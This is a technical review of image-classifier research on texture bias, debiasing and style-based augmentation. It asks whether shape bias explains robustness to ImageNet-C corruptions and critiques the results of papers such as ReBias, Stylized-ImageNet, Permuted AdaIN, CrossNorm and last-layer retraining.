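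StyleAugment also doubles the number of training samples. Each batch of 128 holds 64 photographs and their 64 restyled copies. If an epoch means one pass through the photographs, a network makes about 853 weight updates per epoch with StyleAugment and about 427 with Mixup, and both train for 120 epochs. Bahng and colleagues likewise doubled the training set for Stylized-ImageNet, so the two stylised methods can be compared more fairly with each other than with ReBias, Learning from Failure or Mixup. Neither paper includes a control with standard training for 240 epochs, which would show how much the extra updates contribute.

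The two papers also give different counts of the corruptions they averaged over. Bahng and colleagues describe ImageNet-C as 15 corruptions, while Chun and Park state in a footnote that they used 20. (The benchmark has 15 test corruptions and four extras, for a total of 19.) Yet all six reused rows have identical ImageNet-C scores in both papers, to the decimal, and averaging over extra corruptions would almost certainly have changed them. Either both papers used the same set and one of the counts is wrong, or Chun and Park copied the old scores and tested only the new networks on the larger set, in which case the copied and new rows are not comparable. For example, if five extra corruptions were each ten points easier than the rest, they would raise an average by 2.5 points, which is most of Learning from Failure's gain.

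Chun and Park also tested StyleAugment on all 1,000 classes. ImageNet-C accuracy rose from 30.1% to 35.8% with ResNet-18 and from 36.2% to 43.6% with ResNet-50, while clean accuracy fell by 1.5 and 2.3 points. The baselines were PyTorch's pretrained networks, whereas the StyleAugment networks were trained with AdamP, so the optimiser may again account for part of the gain.

The same table's columns for noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions are too unreliable to use. For the plain ResNet-18, they list 30.8, 18.9, 12.3 and 9.4, which average 17.9, not 30.1. For ResNet-50, they list 41.0% on noise and 16.5% on digital corruptions. The corruption errors that Hendrycks and Dietterich published for a ResNet-50 with the same clean accuracy imply the reverse order, with about 26% on noise and 46% on digital corruptions. The columns probably hold some other quantity under the wrong headings.

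### An attempt to reproduce ReBias

Chakraborty and Das tried to repeat the ReBias experiments with the original code. They report agreement within 1% on Biased MNIST, but some differences were larger. ReBias came within about two points of the original at every level of bias, but when 99.5% of training digits were on their paired background colour, RUBi reached only 65.8%, compared with the 90.4% reported by Bahng and colleagues. Chakraborty and Das also tested weaker biases. When 98% or fewer of the digits were on their paired colour, ReBias was no better than standard training. At 90%, ReBias scored 97.9% and standard training 98.1%. In 9-Class ImageNet, only four classes have at least 30% of their photographs in one texture cluster. Texture clusters and background colours are different kinds of cue, but natural photographs are probably much closer to the weak end of this range, where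 ReBias has no advantage.

The attempt to train ReBias on 9-Class ImageNet failed. Their graphics card had too little memory for batches of 128 images, so they used 16, and the gradients grew without limit after the first epoch. Adding up gradients over eight batches did not help, and Bahng and colleagues confirmed to them that HSIC needs large batches. This is probably because the HSIC formula compares pairs of images within a batch. A batch of 128 images contains 8,128 pairs, while eight batches of 16 contain only 960 in total.

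This failure is only weak evidence against the published ReBias result, because other parts of the attempt also went wrong. Standard training matched the original on clean images (89.0%) but scored 5.9% on ImageNet-A, where Bahng and colleagues had 24.9%. BagNet scored 79.9% on clean images and 0.0% on the texture-unbiased measure, which is hardly possible because the second score reweights the same test photographs. The evaluation code or the reconstructed dataset was probably at fault. Chakraborty and Das report no ImageNet-C results, so their work does not independently confirm the 57.5% for ReBias.

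They also say that the LearnedMixin code released with ReBias does not use the ensemble that defines the method. If they are right, the 27.5% in the table comes from a faulty adaptation and is not evidence against LearnedMixin itself.

### What later debiasing papers measure

In *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) compared eight debiasing methods with standard training under the same rules. They found that the papers behind ReBias and Learning from Failure do not state how the settings were chosen or which stage of training was evaluated. They therefore chose both the settings and the stage by the harmonic mean of accuracy on images that follow the bias and accuracy on images that break it.

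Their experiments also covered weaker biases than earlier papers had used. On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, 20% of the training images broke this pattern in the mildest setting. Standard training scored 79.2%, ReBias 79.3% and Learning from Failure 72.9%. In the mildest setting of a face dataset where age correlates with gender, the same methods scored 95.5%, 96.4% and 83.6%, respectively. Learning from Failure gives extra weight to hard images, which can evidently lower accuracy a lot when the bias is mild. This is another reason to doubt that it would beat a well-trained baseline on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

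None of their four datasets is ImageNet-C. Barbano and colleagues also leave it out, although they test on 9-Class ImageNet and ImageNet-A, and the earlier papers that used those datasets had included it. Their method, which evens out the distances between images that share a bias and images that do not, reached 35.7% on ImageNet-A, compared with 30.5% for standard training.

They do use Corrupted CIFAR-10, as does *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024). This is the kind of test Nam and colleagues built, in which each class is paired with one corruption during training. Despite its name, it does not test robustness to unfamiliar corruptions. In Barbano and colleagues' table, with 0.5% of the training images breaking the pairing, standard training scores 23.1%, ReBias 22.3% and Learning from Failure 28.6%.

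More recent work still treats texture as a standard example of bias. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) lists colour, texture and background among the most studied biases, and removes unwanted features with a single linear layer placed after a frozen network. Two papers from 2022 are too few to show that debiasing research has stopped using ImageNet-C. Only a systematic count of later papers, especially those from 2025 and 2026, could show how many report ImageNet-C results.

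## Training on stylised images, and whether shape bias explains the gain

On the nine-class test, Stylized-ImageNet improved accuracy on corrupted images about twice as much as ReBias did, though it lowered accuracy on clean images. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) introduced the dataset in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* to make networks recognise objects by shape, and they attributed the better results on corrupted images to this greater reliance on shape. If they were right, other ways of reducing texture bias should also help on ImageNet-C. But the gain could also come from the variety that stylisation adds to the training images. In that case, Stylized-ImageNet is a form of data augmentation, and its success is little evidence that debiasing improves robustness.

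### Measuring texture bias

A photograph of a cat shows both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so you can't tell from a correct answer which one the network used. Geirhos and colleagues separated shape from texture with cue-conflict images, such as a cat's shape covered in elephant skin. They started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, all from 16 categories, and kept only pictures that all four networks under test classified correctly. They combined these into 1,280 cue-conflict images by style transfer, which redraws one image with the colours and textures of another.

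The network makes a shape decision if it names the category of the object, and a texture decision if it names the category of the texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) writes the measure as

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}},$$

where the two $N$s count the decisions of each kind. Shape bias was 22% for ResNet-50, 17% for VGG-16 and 43% for AlexNet. For ten people who saw the same images briefly, it was 96%.

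The shape-bias ratio ignores images on which the network names neither category. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that a ResNet-50 chose the shape category on 11.7% of images and the texture category on 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%. It chose neither on the other 40%.

The images also have flaws. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues often used a picture of many copies of the object as the "texture", so a clock texture contains the outlines of clocks. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects that the texture cues keep colour and pieces of contour, and that people answered by clicking on icons, which may have encouraged them to match shapes. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) avoids conflicting cues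 by extracting shape and texture separately. These flaws probably matter less for comparing two networks on the same images than for measuring how biased one network is overall.

### What stylisation keeps and removes

Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet by rendering every ImageNet photograph once in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. They used AdaIN, which Huang and Belongie (2017) introduced in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*. StyleAugment later applied AdaIN to pairs of photographs.

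AdaIN matches the mean and standard deviation of each feature map separately. A feature map, or channel, records how strongly the network detects one feature, such as a kind of brushstroke, at each position in the image.

Every position in a channel gets the same rescaling and shift, so the places where a feature responds most strongly don't move, and a stylised photograph of a lemur keeps the lemur's outline. Each channel takes on the painting's average and spread, so if the painting is full of a certain brushstroke, the stylised photograph will be too. The choice of painting doesn't depend on the class, so the new textures and colours don't help a network identify the object.

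Geirhos and colleagues checked whether stylisation removes local information about the class with BagNets, which can use only small patches of an image. The BagNet with the smallest patches, nine pixels wide, reached a top-5 accuracy (the true class is among the first five guesses) of 70.0% on ImageNet but only 10.0% when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet. ResNet-50 fell much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%. Stylisation evidently removes most of the local information. It also gives the training set far more variety in colour, contrast and fine detail, and the BagNet results don't establish which of these two effects matters for robustness to corruptions.

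### Corruption error on the full benchmark

Geirhos and colleagues tested four versions of ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet-C.

| Training images | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.6 | 69.3 |
| Both together, then ImageNet alone | 76.7 | 73.8 |

Training on both sets together lowered mCE by 7.4. Multiplying the corruption errors by AlexNet's error rates gives a mean corrupted accuracy of about 45%, compared with 39% for the standard network. By the same calculation, accuracy improved by about 13 points on noise, 6 on digital corruptions, 4 on blurs and 3 on weather (including brightness). Performance on zoom blur and brightness got slightly worse. Further training on clean ImageNet restored the lost clean accuracy but reversed more than half of the mCE improvement.

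The network trained only on stylised images had a shape bias of 81%, yet its mCE was slightly worse than the standard network's. It was also 16 points less accurate on clean images. Both networks averaged about 39% accuracy on corrupted images, so corruption lowered the stylised network's accuracy by about 21 points and the standard network's by 37. The stylised network had a higher corruption error than the standard one on defocus blur (88.8 against 74.7) and JPEG compression (89.3 against 76.8). Geirhos and colleagues saw the same weakness to blur in a separate test and suggested that the network relied on sharp edges. Blur removes outlines as well as texture, so recognising objects by their outlines does little to protect against it.

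The comparison also doesn't control for training time. The jointly trained network started from one already trained on ImageNet, then trained for 45 more epochs on a dataset twice as large. No standard network in the comparison had the same extra training.

### Labels for both shape and texture

Relying on shape alone is a bias too, since telling a lemon from an orange takes texture. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, therefore train networks to use both cues. They take pairs of training photographs at random and use AdaIN to give one the texture of the other. They set the strength of the style transfer to one half, so some of the original texture remains, and generate new images throughout training. The label of each image is a mixture,

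$$\tilde{y} = \gamma\, y_s + (1-\gamma)\, y_t ,$$

where $y_s$ is the label of the photograph that supplied the shape and $y_t$ that of the photograph that supplied the texture. With their choice of $\gamma = 0.8$, a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon counts as 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon.

The generated images look different from photographs, so a batch normalization layer that averaged over both would store statistics that suit neither. Li and colleagues give the network two sets of these layers, one for photographs and one for generated images, and use only the layers for photographs at test time.

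| Backbone | Clean accuracy, standard (%) | Clean accuracy, debiased (%) | mCE, standard | mCE, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.4 | 76.9 | 75.0 | 67.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.0 | 78.9 | 69.8 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.6 | 79.8 | 67.2 | 58.9 |

On ResNet-50, this method lowered mCE by 7.5, almost exactly as much as joint training on Stylized-ImageNet did. Its advantage is that it raised clean accuracy by half a point, whereas joint training lowered it by a point and a half. The 67.5 isn't directly comparable with the earlier 69.3, because the two papers' standard networks differ by 1.7 in mCE.

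It is unclear how much the mixed labels contribute. Li and colleagues also trained one network on the same kind of images with only shape labels and another with only texture labels, then combined their predictions. The pair had an mCE of 68.6, achieving most of the improvement without mixed labels. But combining two networks usually reduces error, and the paper's tables don't give an mCE for either network alone. Li and colleagues also trained a standard ResNet-50 for twice as long. Its clean accuracy stayed at 76.4%, but the tables omit its mCE. Chun and Park found in a test on nine classes that mixing the labels made StyleAugment less accurate on corrupted images.

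Li and colleagues also list an mCE of 53.6 for a ResNet-50 trained with two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix. That is 13.9 lower than their own result, although clean accuracy was about a point lower.

### The argument from shape bias to robustness

The case for shape bias as the cause goes as follows:

1. Training on stylised images increases shape bias.
2. Training on stylised images lowers corruption error.
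3. Therefore, increasing shape bias lowers corruption error.

There is good evidence that training on stylised images increases shape bias and improves robustness to corruptions, but this doesn't show that shape bias causes the improvement, because one change in training can have two separate effects. Geirhos and colleagues plausibly suggest that shape bias helps because noise, rain and snow easily distort local texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable. Their results don't fit this explanation neatly. The network with a shape bias of 81% was trained only on stylised images and had a mean corruption error (mCE, where lower is better) of 77.3. The mCE of 69.3 came from the network trained on both stylised and ordinary images.

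A proper test would increase shape bias without stylisation, or stylise the images while leaving some of their texture useful. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) did both in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*.

### Separating shape from style

Mummadi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 25,784 images from 20 ImageNet classes. To increase shape bias without stylisation, they turned the photographs into edge maps, which are black-and-white outlines with no texture. They also applied painting styles to the edge maps, and made a third set by blending these stylised edge maps half and half with the original photographs.

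Every network except the standard one trained first on altered images, then on a mixture of altered images and photographs. All of them classified about 87% of clean images correctly, so differences in clean accuracy can't explain the results. The table shows decision counts for 100 cue-conflict images, and the shape-bias column is the usual ratio of those counts.

| Altered training images | Shape decisions | Texture decisions | Shape bias (%), calculated | Mean corrupted accuracy (%) |
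|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape decisions, but accuracy on corrupted images fell by 2.7 points. The network that made the most shape decisions was 6 points less accurate on corrupted images than the one trained on stylised photographs. The most accurate network on corrupted images made 22 shape decisions, the fewest of any network trained on altered images. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that shape bias is a by-product and that stylisation works as a strong form of augmentation.

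Part of their case depends on how they measure shape bias. They rank networks by the number of shape decisions, which puts edge maps above stylised photographs. Ranking by shape decisions as a share of shape and texture decisions reverses the order, with 75% for the edge-trained network and 94% for the stylised one, because the edge-trained network also makes more texture decisions. A second test supports their ranking. When they cut images into a 4×4 grid and shuffled the pieces, accuracy was 28.4% for the edge-trained network and 35.6% for the stylised one, which suggests that the edge-trained network depends more on how the parts are arranged. With either measure, edge maps increased shape bias without improving accuracy on corrupted images, and the blended images produced less shape bias than stylised photographs but better accuracy.

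Mummadi and colleagues also randomly changed the averages and spreads of the edge-trained network's internal features during training, which they apparently didn't do for the standard network in this table. Their DenseNet-121 experiments include closer comparisons. Training on edge maps first and photographs afterwards raised the number of shape decisions from 55 to 164 out of 400, but accuracy on corrupted images barely changed, from 62.7% to 62.4%. Blending plain edge maps with photographs raised accuracy from 62.7% to 65.0%, and adding painting styles to the edges before blending raised it another 14 points, to 79.0%.

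Mummadi and colleagues found the same pattern with 200 classes, with three other architectures and with a different kind of normalization. Training on edge maps before stylised photographs led to more decisions based on shape and lower accuracy on corrupted images. The loss was between 2.6 and 6.1 points across all six settings. They also found that styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as paintings.

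These results are strong evidence against the idea that more shape bias means more robustness, but a moderate shift away from texture could still account for part of the gain. Every network that did much better on corrupted images was also more shape-biased than the standard one, and no variant added styles while keeping shape bias at its original level. The tables also have no error bars, and the main experiment is small. Training on stylised photographs improved results by 13 points in that experiment, but by only about six on the full ImageNet-C.

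In another experiment, they froze all the convolutional filters of a standard network and trained only the scale and shift values in its normalization layers, using images with the corruption under test. Accuracy rose from 61.3% to 82.7% on speckle noise and from 43.0% to 77.3% on Gaussian blur. These are not valid benchmark scores, since the training images had the test corruption, but they suggest that the network had already learned features that survive corruption and was giving them too little weight.

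Hermann and colleagues similarly found that a linear classifier attached to the last feature maps of a frozen ResNet-50 could identify the shape category in 66.2% of cue-conflict images, although the network's own output matched that category in only 16.3%.

### Ordinary augmentation also changes shape bias

Hermann and colleagues increased shape bias without any style transfer. They added ordinary augmentations to a ResNet-50 one after another:

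| Training | Shape bias (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| + Gaussian blur | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + Gaussian noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| + larger crops | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| + more frequent augmentation | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| + longer training | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

Standard training uses random crops that can be as small as 8% of the photograph, and a crop that small may show an animal's fur but not its outline. Raising the minimum to 64% increased shape bias by 12.6 points. Hermann and colleagues concluded that texture bias comes mostly from the training data. Replacing convolution with attention (a different way of combining information from nearby positions) made little difference.

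Gaussian noise, one of the 15 ImageNet-C test corruptions, raised shape bias to 30.7% when used alone, more than any other single augmentation tested. A network trained on noise would probably score better on noisy test images because it had seen noise before, and it would also have a higher shape bias. Comparing it with a standard network would therefore show higher shape bias alongside greater robustness, even if neither caused the other.

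Most of the improvement on sketches also came with colour distortion, although shape bias has a more obvious use there because sketches contain hardly any of an object's natural texture. The changes in the last two rows raise shape bias by 13.5 points but do not improve accuracy on sketches.

### Stylising synthetic images

*Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies stylisation to semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. Training on partly stylised images made both a convolutional network and a transformer, an attention-based design, more robust to corruptions. The transformer was slightly more robust to begin with, and the convolutional network gained much more.

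In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (December 2025) combined stylisation with synthetic images from a diffusion model. During training, AdaIN repainted some of the real and some of the synthetic images in styles taken from 1,000 paintings. TrivialAugment also applied a randomly chosen operation, such as a geometric or colour change, to each image. They tested on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and TinyImageNet-C, which apply similar corruptions to much smaller images. They did not test on ImageNet-C. The table gives accuracy on corrupted images for one architecture, WideResNet-28-4.

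| Additions to training | CIFAR-100-C (%) | TinyImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 24.6 |
| Stylisation | 62.3 | 34.8 |
| TrivialAugment | 65.9 | 39.4 |
| Stylisation and TrivialAugment | 70.1 | 44.4 |
| Synthetic images and TrivialAugment | 67.1 | 45.6 |
| All three | 71.6 | 48.0 |

On CIFAR-100-C, stylisation adds 13.4 points by itself but only 4.2 when the network already trains with TrivialAugment. The benefits of the two methods overlap considerably, as we would expect if stylisation helps mainly by varying the training images. TrivialAugment alone also does better than stylisation alone, although it wasn't designed to increase shape bias. Siedel and colleagues prefer the explanation that stylisation hides the unrealistic textures of synthetic images, so the network learns from their shapes. Their ablation changes only the augmentations, so it can't distinguish this effect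 from that of added variety.

Extra data also contributed to the TinyImageNet-C results. The synthetic images for that test came from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, and adding them raised clean accuracy from 62.0% to 73.4% before any stylisation. Siedel and colleagues report the best of three runs for each method, so small differences between methods are hard to trust.

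## Domain-generalization methods tested on ImageNet-C

Geirhos and colleagues used a style-transfer network to repaint ImageNet before training. Several domain-generalization methods make a similar change inside the classifier, by swapping the averages and spreads of feature maps between images. Researchers mostly test these methods on collections like PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. They train on three of these domains and test on the fourth. Researchers have published scores on the 1,000-class ImageNet-C for few of these methods.

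### Permuted AdaIN

*Permuted AdaIN* (Nuriel, Benaim and Wolf, 2020) introduces a method to make networks rely less on global image statistics, such as brightness, contrast and overall colour. After each convolutional layer and just before batch normalization, the method pairs the images in the batch at random and uses AdaIN to replace the channel means and standard deviations of each image's features with those of its partner. Each image keeps its own label. The swaps happen only during training, so the network used at test time is an ordinary ResNet-50.

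Each layer makes the swap with probability 0.01. (The printed formula reverses this, giving 0.01 as the probability of leaving the features unchanged.) ResNet-50 has 53 such layers, so about 40% of training batches include at least one swap. Larger probabilities lowered clean accuracy.

Permuted AdaIN lowered mCE from the baseline's 76.7 to 72.8 and clean error from 22.9% to 22.3%. Multiplying the mCEs by AlexNet's error rates gives a mean corrupted accuracy of about 42% with permuted AdaIN, compared with 39% for the baseline.

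All 15 of the baseline's corruption errors, though, are identical to the ones Hendrycks and Dietterich published for ResNet-50, while its clean error is a full point lower. Two separately trained networks would be unlikely to match on every corruption, so Nuriel and colleagues probably copied the corruption errors and measured the clean error on their own network. If so, the 3.9-point gain is the difference between a network they trained for 300 epochs and an older one from a different training run, and some of it may not come from swapping statistics.

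Nuriel and colleagues' explanation of the gain doesn't fit the results well either. They argue that the method should help most with weather and contrast, which alter global statistics, and least with noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which alter fine detail. The corruption error did fall only slightly for noise, but it fell by 11 points for pixelation, the most of any corruption. It fell by six points for both JPEG compression and contrast, and by an average of three for the four weather corruptions (including brightness).

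Permuted AdaIN also left shape bias roughly unchanged, and a linear classifier attached to the network's features became better at recognising textures. If the gain on ImageNet-C is real, a shift from texture to shape can't explain it.

Nuriel and colleagues tested the method together with AugMix only on CIFAR-100-C, and the combination is untested on ImageNet-C. Average error on corrupted images fell from 38.9% to 37.5% with a DenseNet and from 34.4% to 31.6% with a ResNeXt. Clean error fell by more, from 24.2% to 22.2% with the DenseNet and from 21.0% to 17.3% with the ResNeXt, so the gap between clean and corrupted error grew slightly for both networks. The ResNeXt also got worse on Gaussian noise and frosted glass. The method therefore still improves accuracy on small images when combined with strong augmentation, but this looks like a general improvement in accuracy rather than added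 robustness.

### CrossNorm and SelfNorm

*CrossNorm and SelfNorm for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combines a swap of this kind, CrossNorm, with a correction, SelfNorm, that stays active at test time. CrossNorm exchanges means and standard deviations between two images, or between random crops of them, to add variety during training. In the main ImageNet experiment, it swapped these statistics only in the colour channels of the input images, not in deeper features.

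SelfNorm adjusts the statistics of each feature map $A$ separately:

$$A' = g(\mu,\sigma)\,\sigma\,\frac{A-\mu}{\sigma} + f(\mu,\sigma)\,\mu ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the map's mean and standard deviation, and $f$ and $g$ are small learned functions with values between 0 and 1. The network can thus turn down a channel's average or its contrast when these are unhelpful. Tang and colleagues intend this to bring unfamiliar images closer to the statistics seen in training.

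The table shows both papers' ResNet-50 results, each with its own baseline. IBN, in the last row, is an older domain-generalization design that combines batch normalization with instance normalization, which standardizes each image separately.

| Method | Clean error (%) | Baseline mCE | mCE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted AdaIN | 22.3 | 76.7 | 72.8 | 3.9 |
| CrossNorm | 23.3 | 80.6 | 75.1 | 5.5 |
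| SelfNorm | 23.7 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 6.8 |
| CrossNorm and SelfNorm | 23.3 | 80.6 | 69.7 | 10.9 |
| AugMix | 23.4 | 80.6 | 68.4 | 12.2 |
| CrossNorm, SelfNorm, AugMix and IBN | 22.3 | 80.6 | 62.8 | 17.8 |

The baseline mCE of 80.6 is 3.9 points worse than the usual ResNet-50 figure of 76.7, although both networks have a clean error of 23.9%. Stylised training also scores about four points worse in this paper (73.3) than in the paper by Geirhos and colleagues (69.3). The training or evaluation evidently differs, and the resulting gap is as large as the whole effect of permuted AdaIN. Permuted AdaIN has a lower mCE than CrossNorm, but CrossNorm reduces mCE more from its own paper's baseline.

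The corruption error for contrast fell from 79 to 47, which accounts for 2.1 points of the combined method's 10.9-point gain. Error on the noise corruptions fell by 13 to 17 points, but error on frosted glass fell by only one point and error on zoom blur did not improve.

The last row doesn't isolate what CrossNorm and SelfNorm add to AugMix, because it also includes IBN. Tang and colleagues present its mCE of 62.8, which is 5.6 points below AugMix alone, as evidence that their methods add to AugMix. In their ablation, the version of IBN used in that row lowered mCE from 80.6 to 74.1 on its own. If that 6.5-point gain carried over in full, AugMix with IBN would score 61.9, which is lower than the last row. Gains from separate methods seldom add up in full, so CrossNorm and SelfNorm probably contribute something, but the ablation has no row for AugMix with IBN. Adding SelfNorm to a network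 with IBN lowered mCE by only 1.5 points, and adding CrossNorm to a network with IBN, SelfNorm and AugMix lowered it by 1.3.

The evidence is clearer on the smaller benchmarks because IBN was not part of the combination there. Adding CrossNorm and SelfNorm to AugMix lowered average error from 12.5% to 10.3% on CIFAR-10-C and by 3.6 points on CIFAR-100-C, so they still help on those images when combined with strong augmentation. How much they add to strong augmentation on ImageNet-C is unknown.

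A related method, AdvBN, perturbs feature statistics in directions that make the network's task harder. In *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* (2020), it improved on the baseline for every ImageNet-C corruption type.

### SagNet has no ImageNet-C score

SagNet, which Nam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Domain Gap by Reducing Style Bias*, introduced, goes further than swapping statistics. It splits the network into a feature extractor (the early layers) and two branches, one trained to use content and the other to use style. "Style" here means the channel means and standard deviations, and "content" means the spatial arrangement that remains. Training works as follows:

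1. For the content branch, blend the statistics of each image's features with those of another image, in random proportions, and train the branch and the extractor to predict the original class.
2. For the style branch, keep the image's statistics but put them on another image's spatial arrangement. Train this branch to predict the class of the image that supplied the style.
3. Change the extractor so that the style branch fails, by minimising

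$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K}\log G_s(k),$$

where $G_s(k)$ is the probability that the style branch gives to class $k$, $K$ is the number of classes and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The loss in the third step is lowest when the style branch gives all classes equal probability, so the extractor learns features whose statistics carry little information about the class. At test time, the model uses only the extractor and the content branch.

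On PACS, SagNet raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 79.3% to 83.3%. Without the adversarial branch it reached 82.4%, so most of the gain came from randomising styles, as in the other methods here. Shape bias rose steadily with $\lambda$, but accuracy peaked at $\lambda = 0.1$ and then fell.

Nam, Lee and colleagues left image corruptions to future work. Kalischek, Daudt and colleagues (2022) later retested SagNet and permuted AdaIN in *BiasBed*, but not on ImageNet-C. There is therefore no measurement of SagNet's gain on ImageNet-C, with or without strong augmentation. Its PACS result is a poor substitute because recognising a sketch of a horse is a different problem from recognising a noisy photograph of one.

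### Refitting only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether a network that relies on a shortcut needs to learn new features. Their method, deep feature reweighting, takes a normally trained network and freezes everything except the final layer, which turns features into class scores. It then replaces that layer with a new one, fitted by logistic regression on images where the shortcut is not correlated with the label.

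An experiment on Waterbirds shows why refitting the last layer can work. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of the dataset in which every bird's background matched its type. Its accuracy on the worst group (a combination of bird type and background) was 38.4% on test images that included mismatched backgrounds, but 94% on birds against plain grey. The network had learned what the birds looked like, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. On the standard version of Waterbirds, refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%.

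For ImageNet, they treated texture as the shortcut and used stylised images as data in which texture does not reliably indicate the class. They kept the features of a standard ResNet-50 and retrained only the last layer, either on stylised images alone or on stylised and ordinary images together.

| Network | Training images | Shape bias (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
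| Standard | Ordinary | 21.4 | 76.0 | 39.8 |
| Last layer refitted | Stylised | 34.0 | 65.1 | 36.7 |
| Last layer refitted | Both | 30.6 | 74.5 | 40.7 |
| Whole network trained | Stylised | 81.4 | 60.3 | 38.1 |
| Whole network trained | Both | 34.7 | 74.6 | 45.7 |
| Whole network trained | Both, then ordinary | 20.5 | 76.8 | 42.3 |

Refitting only the last layer on both kinds of image raised ImageNet-C accuracy by 0.9 points, compared with 5.9 points for training the whole network on them. But refitting achieved about 70% of the increase in shape bias that full training did. Texture bias therefore seems to depend largely on the last layer's weights, whereas most of the improvement on corrupted images required changes to the features.

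The network in the last row is 2.5 points more accurate than the standard one on corrupted images, but its shape bias is slightly lower, which is even harder to reconcile with the idea that shape bias causes robustness. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the network's shape features did improve, but that the final training on ordinary images taught the last layer to favour texture again.

The standard features may still contain more that is useful on corrupted images, because the last layer was refitted on stylised images, not corrupted ones, and the best weights for each may differ. In Mummadi and colleagues' experiment with frozen filters, adjusting the normalization layers was enough for a large gain, although they trained on the test corruption. Together the two experiments suggest that corruption distorts the signals as they pass through the network, and that most of the damage can't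 be repaired at the last layer. Refitting the last layer on images with the four extra ImageNet-C corruptions would test this more directly.

The table also has no network trained with AugMix or similar augmentation, so it is unknown whether the 0.9-point improvement would hold for such a network. The method's main attraction is that it takes a few minutes on one graphics card once the features of the 1.2 million stylised images are stored.

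### Why group DRO and invariant risk minimization seldom appear

Two of the best-known methods for training robust classifiers are largely absent from this benchmark. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) applied to neural networks, minimises the error on the worst group of training images. Invariant risk minimization looks for features on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Their objectives are

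$$\text{Group DRO:}\quad \min_h \max_g R_g(h)$$

$$\text{IRM:}\quad \min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{with } w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e,$$

where $R_g$ and $R_e$ are the average losses on group $g$ and environment $e$, $h$ is the whole classifier, $\Phi$ the features and $w$ the final classifier.

Both objectives require a label for each image's group or environment. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that group DRO needs these labels for all training and validation images, and that they are often unavailable. Standard ImageNet training supplies only class labels. If all images are treated as one group or environment, both methods reduce to ordinary training, because the maximum in group DRO is then the average loss, and any classifier that minimises that loss already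 meets the condition in invariant risk minimization.

Group labels alone wouldn't solve the problem either. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) explains that group DRO protects against test data that are a mixture of the training groups. If a test set contains groups in shares $q_g$, its average loss is $\sum_g q_g R_g$, which can't exceed the largest $R_g$. Waterbirds fits this description because its test set has the same four combinations of bird and background in different proportions. Foggy photographs aren't a mixture of any groups of clear ones, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Invariant risk minimization is meant to extrapolate beyond the training environments, but it can only learn to ignore changes that those environments reveal. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the reasons such methods fail include too few environments and labels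 that don't expose the relevant mechanism.

Researchers could create environments by distorting the training images, for example by adding uniform noise in one and changing the colours in another. This would be data augmentation with an extra objective, so a fair test would compare the method with a control trained on the same distorted images using the ordinary loss.

Some variants infer the groups instead. Just Train Twice, for example, uses a first network to pick out images that probably belong to a minority group. Kirichenko and colleagues note that these methods generally still use group labels on validation images to choose their settings. These methods also look for minority groups within the training data, so they have the same limitation as Learning from Failure on clean ImageNet.

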